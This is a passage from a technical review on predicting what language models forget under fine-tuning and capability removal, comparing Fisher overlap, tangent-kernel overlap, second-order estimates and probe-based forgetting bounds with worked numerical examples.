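Doubling s doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so a poor guess about the distance can make the forecast badly wrong. The update may also change direction. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, built a more elaborate forecast from a trial run. It predicted the effects of small changes very well, but in one model, forgetting a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any they had checked.

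Choosing a random direction for Δ requires no knowledge of the edit. If Δ is random noise with variance σ² on every weight, the first term averages to zero and the expected rise in loss is ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Watts and colleagues add such noise as a stand-in for the many ways developers might later change a model. The result measures how fragile a capability is in general. It is the same for every forget set, so it can't show that removing virology would damage medical knowledge more than removing Perl would.

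Adam creates a similar problem for diagonal scores. Its first step changes almost every weight by the same amount, up or down, regardless of the gradient's size. Almost every Δᵢ² is then the same, so ½ Σ FᵢΔᵢ² barely depends on the forget set. Only the first term, which depends on the signs of the changes, can differ much between forget sets.

### Fisher overlap

Fisher overlap avoids estimating the update by comparing the importance scores of two capabilities directly. If a and b are their lists of diagonal scores, the cosine version is

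ρ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlap between importance scores to choose which part of an image-and-text model to edit. The researchers compare scores for questions about a person's life with scores for questions about what is visible in the person's photograph, and prefer parts where the overlap is low. These are empirical Fisher scores because they use the recorded answers. The earlier overlap measure from Kirkpatrick and colleagues takes square roots of the scores before comparing them, which reduces the influence of the few largest.

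The overlap doesn't contain Δ, but it rests on the assumption that the edit moves each weight so that Δᵢ² is proportional to aᵢ, the weight's importance to the target. The second-order damage to the other capability, ½ Σ bᵢΔᵢ², is then proportional to Σ aᵢbᵢ, the numerator of the overlap. The assumption is plausible for the first steps of gradient ascent, because weights with large squared gradients on the forget text move furthest. It is less plausible for Adam or for a long training run.

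The cosine's denominator removes the size of the scores, which a forecast needs. If every score for medicine were 100 times larger, the cosine would be the same, but the estimated damage from the same update would be 100 times larger. A developer can use the cosine to compare patterns of dependence, but needs the unscaled scores to estimate a rise in loss.

Diagonal scores can also overstate the overlap between two capabilities. If one capability depends on the sum of two weights and another on their difference, both have diagonal scores of (1, 1), and the cosine between the scores is 1, the highest possible. Yet an edit that changes only the difference does not damage the first capability.

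### Tangent-kernel overlap

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) solve this problem in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* by comparing directions instead of individual weights. They also calculate the update instead of assuming one, by treating the network as linear in its weights. The output for an input x then changes by φ(x) · Δ, where φ(x) is the gradient of the output at the start. This is the neural tangent kernel approximation, which works best for extremely wide networks. The kernel is the table of dot products between the gradients of different examples.

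Let the rows of Φ_S be the gradients for the old task's examples, and the rows of Φ_T those for the new task's. In a linear model trained with squared error, the final update has an exact formula:

Δ = Φ_Tᵀ (Φ_T Φ_Tᵀ + λI)⁻¹ r

Here r is the vector of residuals (the new task's labels minus the model's current outputs), I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large updates. The old task's outputs change by Φ_SΔ. All the quantities in this calculation are available before training.

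To isolate the overlap, Doan and colleagues find the directions in weight space to which each task's outputs respond. With V_S and V_T as the matrices whose columns are these directions, the overlap matrix is V_SᵀV_T. Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two sets of directions. If θ₁ is the smallest angle and σ₁ is the old task's strongest response to any direction, then

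total squared change in old outputs ≤ σ₁² · cos²θ₁ · ‖Δ‖²

Damage can therefore be large only if the old task is sensitive, both tasks use a common direction, and the model has enough left to learn on the new task to make the update long. In the sum-and-difference example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so the bound is correctly zero.

Doan and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that learned 15 digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Accuracy on the first task fell less when the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix was smaller. The theory assumes that the kernel is constant, but it kept changing as the network learned these tasks. The kernel did settle after the first task on a benchmark of small photographs with only 2,500 images per task.

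The theory doesn't fit every removal method, because calculating the residuals requires a desired output. Refusal training has one, but gradient ascent only raises the loss and has no target output. The calculation also needs a lot of memory for a language model. Storing the gradients of 1,000 outputs for a model with seven billion weights means storing seven trillion numbers. Su and colleagues left a related gradient-based method out of their forecast, partly because it scales poorly to large models and partly because it scores individual examples instead of whole forget sets.

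### The same scores can fit very different outcomes

A model with three weights shows how much depends on the update. Suppose the gradients are zero, the weights don't interact, and the diagonal Fisher scores are as follows:

| Capability | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbour | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Distant | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.01 |

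The target could be virology, the neighbour medicine, and the distant capability programming. For the neighbour, the top of the cosine is 9×4 + 1×4 + 0×1 = 40 and the bottom is √82 × √33 ≈ 52, which gives 0.77. Now compare two edits that raise the target loss equally:

| Update | Target loss | Neighbour loss | Distant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1, 0) | +1.13 | +0.52 | +0.005 |
| (0, 1.503, 0) | +1.13 | +4.52 | +1.13 |

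The first edit is fairly selective. The second damages the distant capability as much as the target, and the neighbour four times as much. Yet the importance scores are the same for both edits, so the overlaps are too.

The neighbour's directional curvature is 4 for both updates. Its damage differs because the target's curvature falls from 8.7 along the first update to 1 along the second, so the second edit has to go almost three times as far to remove the same amount. When gradients are negligible, the damage per unit of forgetting is just the ratio of the two curvatures,

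κ(Δ; H_c) / κ(Δ; H_target)

and the length of the update cancels out. A developer who plans to edit until the target loss reaches a set level therefore needs to forecast only the direction.

If the direction of the edit is unknown, the scores give only a range for the ratio of damage to forgetting. With diagonal scores, this ratio always lies between the smallest and largest ratios for the individual weights. For the neighbour, the individual ratios are 4/9, 4 and 1/0, so the damage could be anything from about 0.44 times the forgetting upward, with no limit. If the developer allowed the edit to change only the first weight, the ratio would be exactly 4/9. Restricting an edit to a few layers could narrow a real forecast in the same way.

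Even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the first edit also moves the third weight by 0.5, perhaps because of noise in the training batches. The target loss still rises by 1.13 because the target doesn't use that weight. But the loss on the distant capability, which has an overlap of only 0.01, now rises by 1.13 too, more than the 0.65 rise for the neighbour, which has an overlap of 0.77.

### Why removal strains the expansion

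The examples so far have assumed that the second-order estimate is correct. That assumption may be reasonable for small changes, but removal is supposed to change the target a lot. Suppose the one-weight model again answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p = 0.9. Its weight is also its logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. The loss starts at 0.11, with a slope of 0.1 as the logit falls and a curvature of 0.09. If an edit lowers the logit by d, the second-order estimate of the new loss is 0.11 + 0.1d + 0.045d².

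| Drop in the logit | True loss | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 7.80 | 5.61 |
| 20 | 17.80 | 20.11 |

A drop of 5 takes the probability of the correct answer from 90% to about 6%, a successful removal by most standards, but the estimate understates the increase in loss by about two-fifths because it uses the curvature at the start, which is too low. The curvature rises to 0.25 when the probability reaches 50%, then falls again as the wrong answer becomes more likely. After that, the loss climbs in almost a straight line, while the estimate grows faster and faster and eventually overshoots.

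The expansion is more reliable for ordinary fine-tuning, because the updates shrink as the model learns the new task. Watts and colleagues found that the second-order estimate is usually too high in this setting. Under gradient ascent, the updates don't shrink in this way. Wang and colleagues trace its excessive unlearning to a factor of 1/p in the gradient, where p is the token's probability, which gives more weight to tokens that the model has already largely unlearned. They counteract this by weighting each token by a power of p, which works much like early stopping. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, makes the broader criticism that gradient methods assume local updates can reverse the influence of the forget set.

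The expansion can be inaccurate for the target capability and still work for another. Its accuracy for programming, for example, depends on how much Δ changes the model's answers about programming, and even a large update may barely change them. Forecasts of breadth are therefore more likely to succeed than forecasts of completeness, at least for capabilities that suffer only mild damage. Completeness is also harder to forecast because predicting the loss after the edit doesn't tell us how quickly retraining would restore the capability.

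### What retain-set training changes

Retain-set training changes the direction of the update, but it has almost no effect at the start because the retain loss begins near a minimum, where its gradient is small. In *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025), the retain loss measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, so its gradient is exactly zero before the first step. A forecast based on the starting gradient would therefore be the same with or without this retain loss.

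The retain loss begins to push back as the weights move. If H_r is its Hessian, its gradient after an update Δ is about H_rΔ. Suppose the forget push g_f stays constant and λ is the strength of the retain term. The two balance when λH_rΔ = g_f, which gives

Δ = (1/λ) H_r⁻¹ g_f

The update is smaller in directions where the retain loss bends more sharply. *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (2026) proves that this direction does the least damage to the retain set for a given first-order rise in the forget loss, if H_r is positive in every direction. For example, let g_f be (1, 1) and let the retain loss have curvature 1 along the first weight and 9 along the second. To raise the forget loss by 1, to first order, plain gradient ascent moves both weights by 0.5 and raises the retain loss by 1.25. The best update moves the weights by (0.9, 0.1) and raises the retain loss by 0.45.

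This minimum damage could itself be a forecast, since it needs only g_f and H_r. But the loss on a small retain set is nearly flat in many directions, and if the forget gradient has any component along them, the formula predicts almost no damage. That prediction may be accurate for the retain set but greatly underestimate the damage to other capabilities.

The second edit in the three-weight model could arise if the retain set consists of text that depends only on the first weight. Strong retain training holds that weight in place, so the edit has to remove the target through the second weight. The neighbour's loss then rises by 4.52 instead of 0.52, so retain training has made the damage almost nine times worse, even though the retain loss has hardly changed.

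Methods that project the update can also miss capabilities that the retain text doesn't cover. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* collects gradients from a small batch of retain text and removes the part of the update that would interfere with them. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that projecting out the retain gradient eliminates the first-order change in the retain loss but leaves the curvature term. A capability missing from the retain text doesn't get even the first-order protection unless its gradient happens to resemble one from that text.

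A larger retain set helps, but *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) points out that nobody can list everything a model should keep, so developers have to choose what to cover. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that performance drops most on retain examples whose internal representations are closest to the forget set, and its method trains on those examples more often. For a virology removal, this would favour immunology over unrelated Wikipedia articles. The forecast should then concentrate on capabilities that the retain set leaves out. It should use the update from a trial run that is long enough for the retain loss to start counteracting damage to the capabilities it covers.

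## Does curvature account for what ordinary fine-tuning makes a model forget?

Most tests of curvature as an explanation of forgetting involve ordinary fine-tuning, not deliberate removal. In 2020 Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues used the second-order estimate to put a limit on forgetting. If training on the first task ended at a minimum, a later update Δ raises that task's loss by at most about

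½ λ_max ‖Δ‖²

where λ_max is the curvature in the sharpest direction. They argued that training which ends in a flatter minimum should therefore reduce forgetting. On image benchmarks, they found that dropout, small batches and a large learning rate that later decays did so.

The bound treats the whole update as if it lay in the direction of highest curvature, so it can be very loose. In the three-weight model from the previous section, the distant capability has a largest curvature of 9, and the first edit has a squared length of 0.26. The bound on the rise in loss is 1.17, but the second-order estimate is 0.005 because the edit barely moves the weights in the direction of highest curvature. Replacing λ_max with the curvature along the update turns the bound into the second-order estimate. Forgetting should therefore depend on both the length and the direction of the update.

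### Direction against distance

*MIXSD* (2026) compares these two factors in language models while studying how to teach a model new facts without damaging its other skills. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce fixed answers, many of which it would have been very unlikely to write itself. The paper's alternative samples each token of the training answer from the original model, with the correct answer in the prompt or, with probability λ, without it. The paper also tests self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the token probabilities of a copy given the correct one.

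They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on facts about an invented world, on made-up operations on digits, and on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on five benchmarks: AIME, MATH-500 and GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for programming, and MMLU. For each update they then calculated a Fisher alignment ratio:

R = (Σ F̃ᵢΔᵢ² / ‖Δ‖²) / (average of F̃ᵢ over all weights)

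The F̃ᵢ are empirical Fisher scores for the original model. The numerator is the estimated curvature along the update, and the denominator is the average for a random direction. An R above 1 means the update changed sensitive weights disproportionately.

| Model | Checkpoints | Correlation of forgetting with ‖Δ‖² | Correlation of forgetting with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
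| Qwen3-4B | 45 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

By squared correlation, R accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in forgetting at 4B and about a third at the other sizes. Distance accounts for at most an eighth. When the 4B model learned the invented facts, SFT moved the weights less than any other method but caused the most forgetting, so distance alone explains forgetting poorly.

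R contains the finished update, so none of this is a forecast. The researchers also estimated the Fisher scores on 979 examples from the same five benchmarks they used to measure forgetting. A developer worried about a capability outside the test suite wouldn't have that advantage.

The correlations are also weaker evidence about direction than they appear. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 45 checkpoints provide less evidence than 45 independent tests would. The paper lists R and the accuracy drop for 12 converged checkpoints of each size. At 4B, the three SFT models have the three highest values of R and the three largest drops. Among the other nine, the correlation is −0.16. At 8B, the correlation across all 12 is 0.64, but it falls to about zero without the SFT model trained on SimpleQA. R mostly separates SFT from the gentler methods, which differ from SFT in more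 than the direction of the update.

There is a more basic problem. If the second-order estimate explained forgetting, the best predictor should be R multiplied by the squared distance, since for any one model this product is proportional to ½ Σ F̃ᵢΔᵢ². *MIXSD* doesn't report a correlation for the product. These are the results for the 4B model after it learned the digit operations:

| Training method | ‖Δ‖² | R | Product | Average drop in accuracy |
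|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16.6 | 1.14 | 18.9 | 66.0 points |
| Self-distillation | 23.6 | 0.74 | 17.5 | 5.0 points |
| Mixed answers, λ = 0.3 | 20.9 | 0.86 | 18.0 | 3.4 points |
| Mixed answers, λ = 0.5 | 18.7 | 0.81 | 15.1 | 3.5 points |

The estimate implies that SFT and self-distillation should have done about the same damage, but SFT did 13 times as much. Across the 12 converged checkpoints, the product's correlation with forgetting is 0.52 at 1.7B, 0.06 at 4B and 0.16 at 8B. The samples are small, and a few self-distillation runs that moved very far strongly influence these correlations. Still, the product did much worse than R alone at the two larger sizes, although the theory says R is only half of what determines forgetting.

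One likely reason is that accuracy can collapse without a matching loss of knowledge. Of the wrong answers the 1.7B model gave on MMLU after SFT on a larger set of invented facts, 50.7% named something from the invented world that had nothing to do with the question, and another 48.0% were short stock answers with little or no reasoning. Only 0.4% were genuine attempts at the question. The model had learned a way of responding from its training answers and used it on MMLU too. Fisher scores estimate how much less probable the correct answers become, and a small change in those probabilities may be enough to switch the model to a different style of response.

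R also has no natural threshold for severe forgetting. The researchers describe values above 1 as more likely to cause forgetting, but one 1.7B model lost 51.5 points with an R of 0.49, while an 8B model lost only 2.2 points with an R of 1.48.

The researchers' own explanation starts with how improbable the training answers are under the original model, which a developer can measure before training. In the SFT answers for the factual datasets, 27% to 42% of tokens had a probability below about 1 in 3,000. With mixed answers at λ = 0.3, the share was 4% to 8%. This share could become a forecast of forgetting for refusal training, but not for gradient ascent, which has no target answers. The paper doesn't report how closely the share tracks forgetting from run to run.

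### Flatter models forget less

Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence that curvature matters, because they changed it. They pretrained models in ways meant to leave the loss flatter, mainly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), then fine-tuned them and measured the rise in loss on pretraining text. At each step, SAM moves the weights a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training away from weights where a small change would raise the loss sharply, but takes about twice the usual compute per step. The comparison models were trained with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam.

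More aggressive fine-tuning usually teaches a model more but also makes it forget more, so the models compared had all reached the same loss on the new task. In one comparison, models with 60 million weights were pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on StarCoder, a code dataset. Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model, a reduction of 80%. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so the reduction can't be explained by slower pretraining alone, which would have left the SAM models with less to forget.

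Two simpler changes, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final phase of learning-rate decay, had similar effects. Both reduced forgetting even at settings that made the pretrained model slightly worse. Watts and colleagues also measured the curvature along the finished fine-tuning updates and found it lower in models trained with SAM or with higher peak learning rates. They attribute the reduced forgetting to this lower curvature, not to smaller updates. Any one of these changes could have reduced forgetting for some other reason, but it is less likely that all of them did.

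They then tried SAM on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights that had already trained on four trillion tokens. They continued training it on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or AdamW, fine-tuned both versions, and measured the drop in their average score on ten benchmarks. With SAM, the drop was 31% smaller than with AdamW after fine-tuning on MetaMath and 22% smaller after StackMathQA, both mathematics datasets, and 35% smaller after Tülu-3, a set of instructions and responses.

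The paper is inconsistent about the fourth dataset, MusicPile, which contains text about music. The results section counts it among the improvements but gives no figure. The conclusion lists it as the case where SAM did not reduce forgetting, and calls for research into why. The safest count is three successes out of four. The failure would be surprising, because MusicPile was one of the two datasets where SAM helped the small models most. If an effect can be large at 60 million weights and absent at a billion, a forecast calibrated on small models may be unreliable for larger ones.

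It's also unclear whether a flatter model would suffer less collateral damage from a removal, because Watts and colleagues didn't test any. The ability being removed is itself an old one, so SAM may flatten the loss on it too. The damage to medicine for a given loss of virology depends on the ratio of their curvatures. If SAM halves both, the ratio stays the same, and the edit has to move the weights further to remove the virology and does the same damage to medicine. SAM would help only if it flattened the loss on medicine more than the loss on virology.

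### How accurate is the second-order estimate?

The same team checked whether the estimate gives the right amount of forgetting. They fine-tuned the 60-million-weight models on StarCoder at a range of learning rates and calculated ½ΔᵀHΔ from each run's update. Then they compared the predicted pretraining loss with the observed loss.

The prediction was usually too high. The error was small at low fine-tuning learning rates and grew as the rate increased. It was also small for models with short pretraining and much larger for those with long pretraining. The error was smaller for SAM models than for AdamW models, and among AdamW models it was smallest for those with the highest peak learning rates in pretraining.

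The estimate works best for gentle fine-tunes, which developers have less reason to worry about. It also works best for briefly trained models, but developers usually train for a long time. The estimate was loosest for models that had seen 3,200 tokens per weight, and OLMo-2-1B had seen roughly 4,000.

If an estimate is reliably too high, a developer can at least trust it when it predicts that an edit is harmless. It could also rank edits correctly, although Watts and colleagues present the comparison as curves and don't report how well the estimate ranks different fine-tunes. But the estimate may not be too high for removals. In the one-weight example, it was too low for a successful removal because the curvature rose as the weight changed. It could be too low for the same reason for a neighbouring capability that loses a lot of its confidence.

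These errors arose even with the real update, which a forecast would have to guess.

### Cheaper stand-ins for curvature

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* looks for sensitive directions in the weights themselves, which would avoid having to estimate a Hessian or a full Fisher matrix. It uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into patterns that each link one input direction to one output direction. A pattern's singular value gives its strength. The researchers rewrote the gradients of individual examples in terms of these directions and added up the squares, which gives the Fisher information in each part of the matrix.

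The block formed by the strongest input and output directions made up about 5% of the matrix but held about 20% of the Fisher information, compared with an average of about 5% for a random block of that size. The pattern appeared in an 8B Llama model and in 3B and 7B Qwen models, but the researchers show it only for the first attention layer. Even there, about 80% of the Fisher information lies outside the block. A developer also can't tell from this overlap between strong and sensitive directions whether medicine and virology depend on the same directions.

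Their method penalizes changes inside the block while the model trains on mathematics. They evaluated Qwen2.5-7B on six benchmarks outside mathematics, with four answers per question. The average was 54.1 before training, 52.7 after SFT and 53.4 with the penalty, so protecting the block prevented about half of a small loss. In a separate evaluation with one answer per question, a uniform penalty on all weight changes preserved more, scoring 55.2 compared with 53.2 for the block penalty and 55.3 for the original model. But the model trained with the uniform penalty improved by only 0.6 points in mathematics, compared with 2.7 for the one trained with the block penalty. Limiting the penalty to the block seems useful mainly because it leaves the model more room to learn.

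The Llama model is harder to explain by curvature. SFT on mathematics raised its average on the six other benchmarks from 41.6 to 43.3. A curvature term built from Fisher scores can never be negative, so on its own it can only predict damage or no change. The researchers attribute the improvement to the first-order term. In Llama, the gradients for mathematics and for the other benchmarks mostly agreed, so learning mathematics helped with the others. In the Qwen models, the agreement was weaker and changed sign between layers.

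A still cheaper approach would ignore gradients and look only at the shape of a weight matrix. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested this on 108 models with between 4 and 75 million weights. They varied the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and amount of training data. Their main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activations into a score for each possible token. If pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

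exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

It equals the number of directions when all are equally strong, and 1 when a single direction dominates.

After fine-tuning on Python code, the models had very similar losses on pretraining text, largely regardless of their effective rank. Models with a higher effective rank had forgotten slightly more. Loss rose more in models that had started with a lower loss, but this is almost automatic when all the models end with about the same loss. None of the other measures tested of the geometry of the unembedding matrix and the final activations reliably predicted performance. Effective rank mainly reflected training choices such as batch size and weight decay.

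This is a good reason not to forecast from the weights alone, but it is weak evidence against curvature. Effective rank takes no account of any particular capability or update. The fine-tuning also used learning rates only 10% below those of pretraining, and updates that large may have erased any initial differences between the models. Kulkarni and colleagues did find a clear effect when they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, as those with a very low effective rank degraded the most.

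### Which capability goes?

The tests of curvature above mostly try to explain one average, either accuracy over several benchmarks or loss over all pretraining text.

The compression test on OLMo-2-1B shows how such an average can hide large differences between benchmarks. Watts and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits, which lowered the AdamW model's average score by 4.3 points. More than half of that drop came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 44.0% to 21.6%. SAM reduced the average drop by 40%, but about four-fifths of its advantage over AdamW after compression came from GSM8K. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension, the compressed SAM model did worse than the compressed AdamW one.

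In *MIXSD*, the order of the damage can reverse from one capability to another. These are the accuracies of the 4B model after it learned the invented facts:

| | Before | SFT | Self-distillation | Mixed, λ = 0.3 | Mixed, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment ratio R | – | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| AIME | 62.9% | 6.7% | 15.0% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.2% | 33.2% | 74.4% | 93.0% | 94.8% |
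| GSM8K | 92.6% | 23.4% | 83.9% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| HumanEval | 86.0% | 84.8% | 76.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| MMLU | 77.6% | 68.1% | 53.7% | 50.4% | 59.9% |

A higher R goes with a larger average drop in all four cases. But SFT, which has the highest R, lowered MMLU scores the least, so a developer who used R to choose the safest update for general knowledge would have rejected it. SFT ruined the model's mathematics but hardly affected its programming.

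R can't rank capabilities because it gives one number for the whole update. It pools the Fisher scores from all five benchmarks and may not weight them evenly. The researchers summed the log-probability over each answer before taking the gradient, so a long worked mathematics solution could count for far more than a short MMLU answer. That would explain why R tracks the damage to mathematics so well.

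Computing Fisher scores separately for each benchmark would allow a fairer test. Each update would then have five ratios, one per capability, and the researchers could check whether the MMLU ratio was lowest for SFT. If it was, curvature would explain even the reversal. The models, updates and questions for this test already exist, but the paper reports only the pooled ratio.

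## Do measurements taken at the start of a run predict how it ends?

A developer who wants to forecast damage has to measure something near the start of the run and extrapolate. Su and Zhang tested how well this works by fine-tuning language models on new material and trying to predict which of 64 protected facts each model would forget.

Su and Zhang invented most of the facts. A model first learned 320 associations, each linking a made-up entity to one of four labels, and then trained on 128 new ones. In other experiments, the protected facts were real ones that the model already knew, and the new material was 256 false statements about other subjects. The models had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. All training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For the new material, they used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes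 each step along the gradient of a small random batch. Most runs lasted only 40 steps.

### Nudging a run

The margin of a fact shows how close the model is to getting it wrong:

margin = log p(correct answer) − log p(strongest wrong answer)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and the most likely wrong answer has a probability of 0.3, the margin is log 2, or about 0.69. Su and Zhang checked the margins every ten steps and counted a fact as forgotten if its margin was below zero at any check.

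They began with a reference run, a complete run on the new material with a fixed order of batches. Then they replayed it with small nudges, which they call probes. At a chosen step they moved the weights by 0.02 in one direction, continued with the same batches, and recorded the margins. They repeated this with a nudge the opposite way. The difference between the two margins, divided by 0.04, is the response coefficient q for that direction. They used eight directions, taken from the margin gradients of 16 protected facts. If a new nudge has components u₁ to u₈ along these directions, the predicted change in a later margin is

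q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ + … + q₈u₈

This response model is first-order, like a prediction from the starting gradient, but it also includes the effect of all the training after the nudge.

The model predicted the effects of new small nudges very well. Across six models from three families, predicted and measured changes had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 at a low learning rate, and 0.939 to 0.995 in three runs at higher rates. This accuracy depended on the choice of directions. With random directions, the correlation was 0.057 because the nudges changed the margins by less than the computation's rounding noise.

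### Five failed predictions

Su and Zhang then used the response model to make five predictions about forgetting. They preregistered each one, which means that they wrote down what would count as success before testing it on new data. All five failed:

| Prediction | Result on new data |
|---|---|
| Each fact's probability of being forgotten | Average error of 0.060, above the limit of 0.05 |
| Changing the direction of added noise changes the forgetting rate by 0.145 | Change of 0.032 (95% interval −0.043 to 0.105) |
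| Drift in the response coefficients shows which facts the model predicts badly | Rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 |
| Runs with identical margins have the same range of futures | Futures differed (p = 0.00035) |
| Two directions are enough to predict how runs diverge | Predicted the amount fairly well but got the direction wrong |

The probabilities narrowly missed their target, and all the errors were false alarms. The result for identical margins is a bigger problem for forecasting from test scores, because two models can have the same margin on every protected fact and later lose different ones.

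The predictions likely failed because the runs moved the weights far beyond the range in which Su and Zhang had checked the response model. In Qwen3-0.6B, they had checked it for nudges of length up to 0.080, where its relative error was already 37%. The typical margin was 0.71, and a nudge of length 1 would change it by about 0.50, so forgetting a fact takes a movement of about 1.4, about 18 times the largest nudge they had checked. Random variation between batches alone moves the weights by about 0.77 over 40 steps, so every run leaves the checked range even if the model forgets nothing.

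Other work finds that first-order predictions are accurate only near the weights at which they were computed. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) changed one layer of Qwen3-4B along the gradient of an answer's score. The prediction closely matched the actual change for steps of length up to 0.01 but was no longer accurate at 0.1. Similarly, the second-order estimate that Watts and colleagues tested became less accurate at higher learning rates.

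One remedy is to renew the approximation during the run. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) did this for models with 150 million weights, making a new linear approximation after every tenth of the training run. Training these approximations closely reproduced the real loss curve. But each renewal needs weights from further along the run, which a forecaster doesn't have. Another remedy is to keep the weights close enough to their starting values for the approximation to hold. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a penalty on distance can do this, though a strong penalty may also limit what the model learns. In a removal, such a penalty could prevent the model from forgetting the target.

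### What local measurements can't settle

Su and Zhang also prove two theorems about forecasts from local measurements. The first is a coupling bound, which compares the real training process with the local model when their random draws are matched as closely as possible. The two runs match until a small error separates them or the real run leaves the region where the local model was accurate. The forecast probability of any outcome can therefore be wrong by at most the sum of the errors at each step plus the probability of leaving the region. For Qwen3-0.6B the probability of leaving is practically 1, so the bound puts no useful limit on the forecast's error.

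The other theorem shows that, for any region around the starting weights, there are two smooth systems that are identical inside it but whose probabilities of a later event can differ by as much as 1. This holds even if the systems agree in their noise and in all their derivatives up to any chosen order, so measuring the Hessian more precisely at the start can't remove the ambiguity.

This worst-case result shows only that local measurements can't rule out such erratic behavior, not that real networks behave this way. A forecaster who has seen many finished runs can also use some knowledge of how networks usually behave further from the point of measurement.

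### Bounding the risk

Su and Zhang therefore turned to a more modest goal, an upper limit on the probability that a run makes the model forget a given fact. The limit depends mainly on two quantities. The distance a is how far the fact's margin stays above a line just over zero (0.01) at its lowest point in the reference run. R measures how much the response coefficients change during the run, expressed as the largest shift this could cause in the margin. (It is unrelated to the alignment ratio R in *MIXSD*.) If a′ = a − R is positive, the bound is

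probability of forgetting ≤ exp(−a′² / (2(V + ca′/3)))

Here V is twice the estimated variance that random batches add to the margin over the whole run, and c is the most that the randomness in a single step can change the margin. The formula comes from Freedman's inequality, which bounds the chance that a sum of random steps ever drifts past a given distance. Su and Zhang certify a fact if the bound is below 0.05.

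Suppose a fact has a = 0.7, V = 0.02 and c = 0.05. Its bound depends heavily on R:

| R | a′ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.0004 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 or more | 0 or less | None |

The full bound uses the measured R. A simplified version sets R to 0 for every fact and would certify this fact in all four rows. A more cautious version also sets R to 0 but replaces the estimated variance with its largest possible value.

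Su and Zhang tested the bounds under 112 conditions, each a combination of model, dataset, learning rate and random seed. In each condition, they reran the same fine-tune, usually 32 times, with the batches in different orders. A bound failed in a condition if the model forgot some certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed. The percentages below cover only facts that survived the reference run.

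| Bound | Facts certified | Conditions where it failed | Times a model forgot a certified fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 81.0% | 14 | 344 in 118,928 |
| Complete | 23.8% | 0 | 0 in 34,256 |
| Largest possible variance | 17.3% | 0 | 0 in 24,688 |

The last column is stronger evidence than the one before it. With 32 runs, the test detects a failure for a fact whose bound is 0.05 only if the fact disappears in at least eight of them. But zero failures in over 34,000 chances would be very unlikely if the complete bound were often wrong by much. The evidence is still empirical, because the proof covers a linear approximation of the margin and not the model itself.

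The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, and R was at least as large as a for all of them. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so they tested it under 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all 43. The simplified bound failed on only three facts, which also had R ≥ a but are too few to test the pattern well.

A large R is a poor predictor that a model will forget a fact, since most facts with R ≥ a survived every test run. It does indicate higher risk, as 63.1% of facts with R ≥ 16a were forgotten in at least one run.

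Another of their rules decided, for a whole condition, whether the simplified bound was safe to use. It made no errors on the earlier conditions but failed in 5 of the 31 new ones in the main study. The number of times a model forgot a fact also depended on the seed, ranging from 0 to 233 for Qwen3-0.6B at one learning rate, so a bound calculated for one starting point can't be reused for another.

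### What the probes cost

The probes need more than the starting weights because they replay a finished reference run, so the first edited model already exists when they are used. The bounds add information about the risk that the same recipe, with its batches in another order, would make the model forget something. This is useful if many people will repeat the same fine-tune, for example to adapt a shared model for different users, but less useful to someone who needs only one edited model.

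For a 40-step run, the probes took a median of 38 times as much computation as one test run. A developer could instead repeat the fine-tune and check whether a fact survives. If it survives 59 runs in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that the risk of losing it is below 5%. The probes take about a third less computation than those 59 runs at 40 steps, but more at 80 steps, where they are equivalent to 68 runs.

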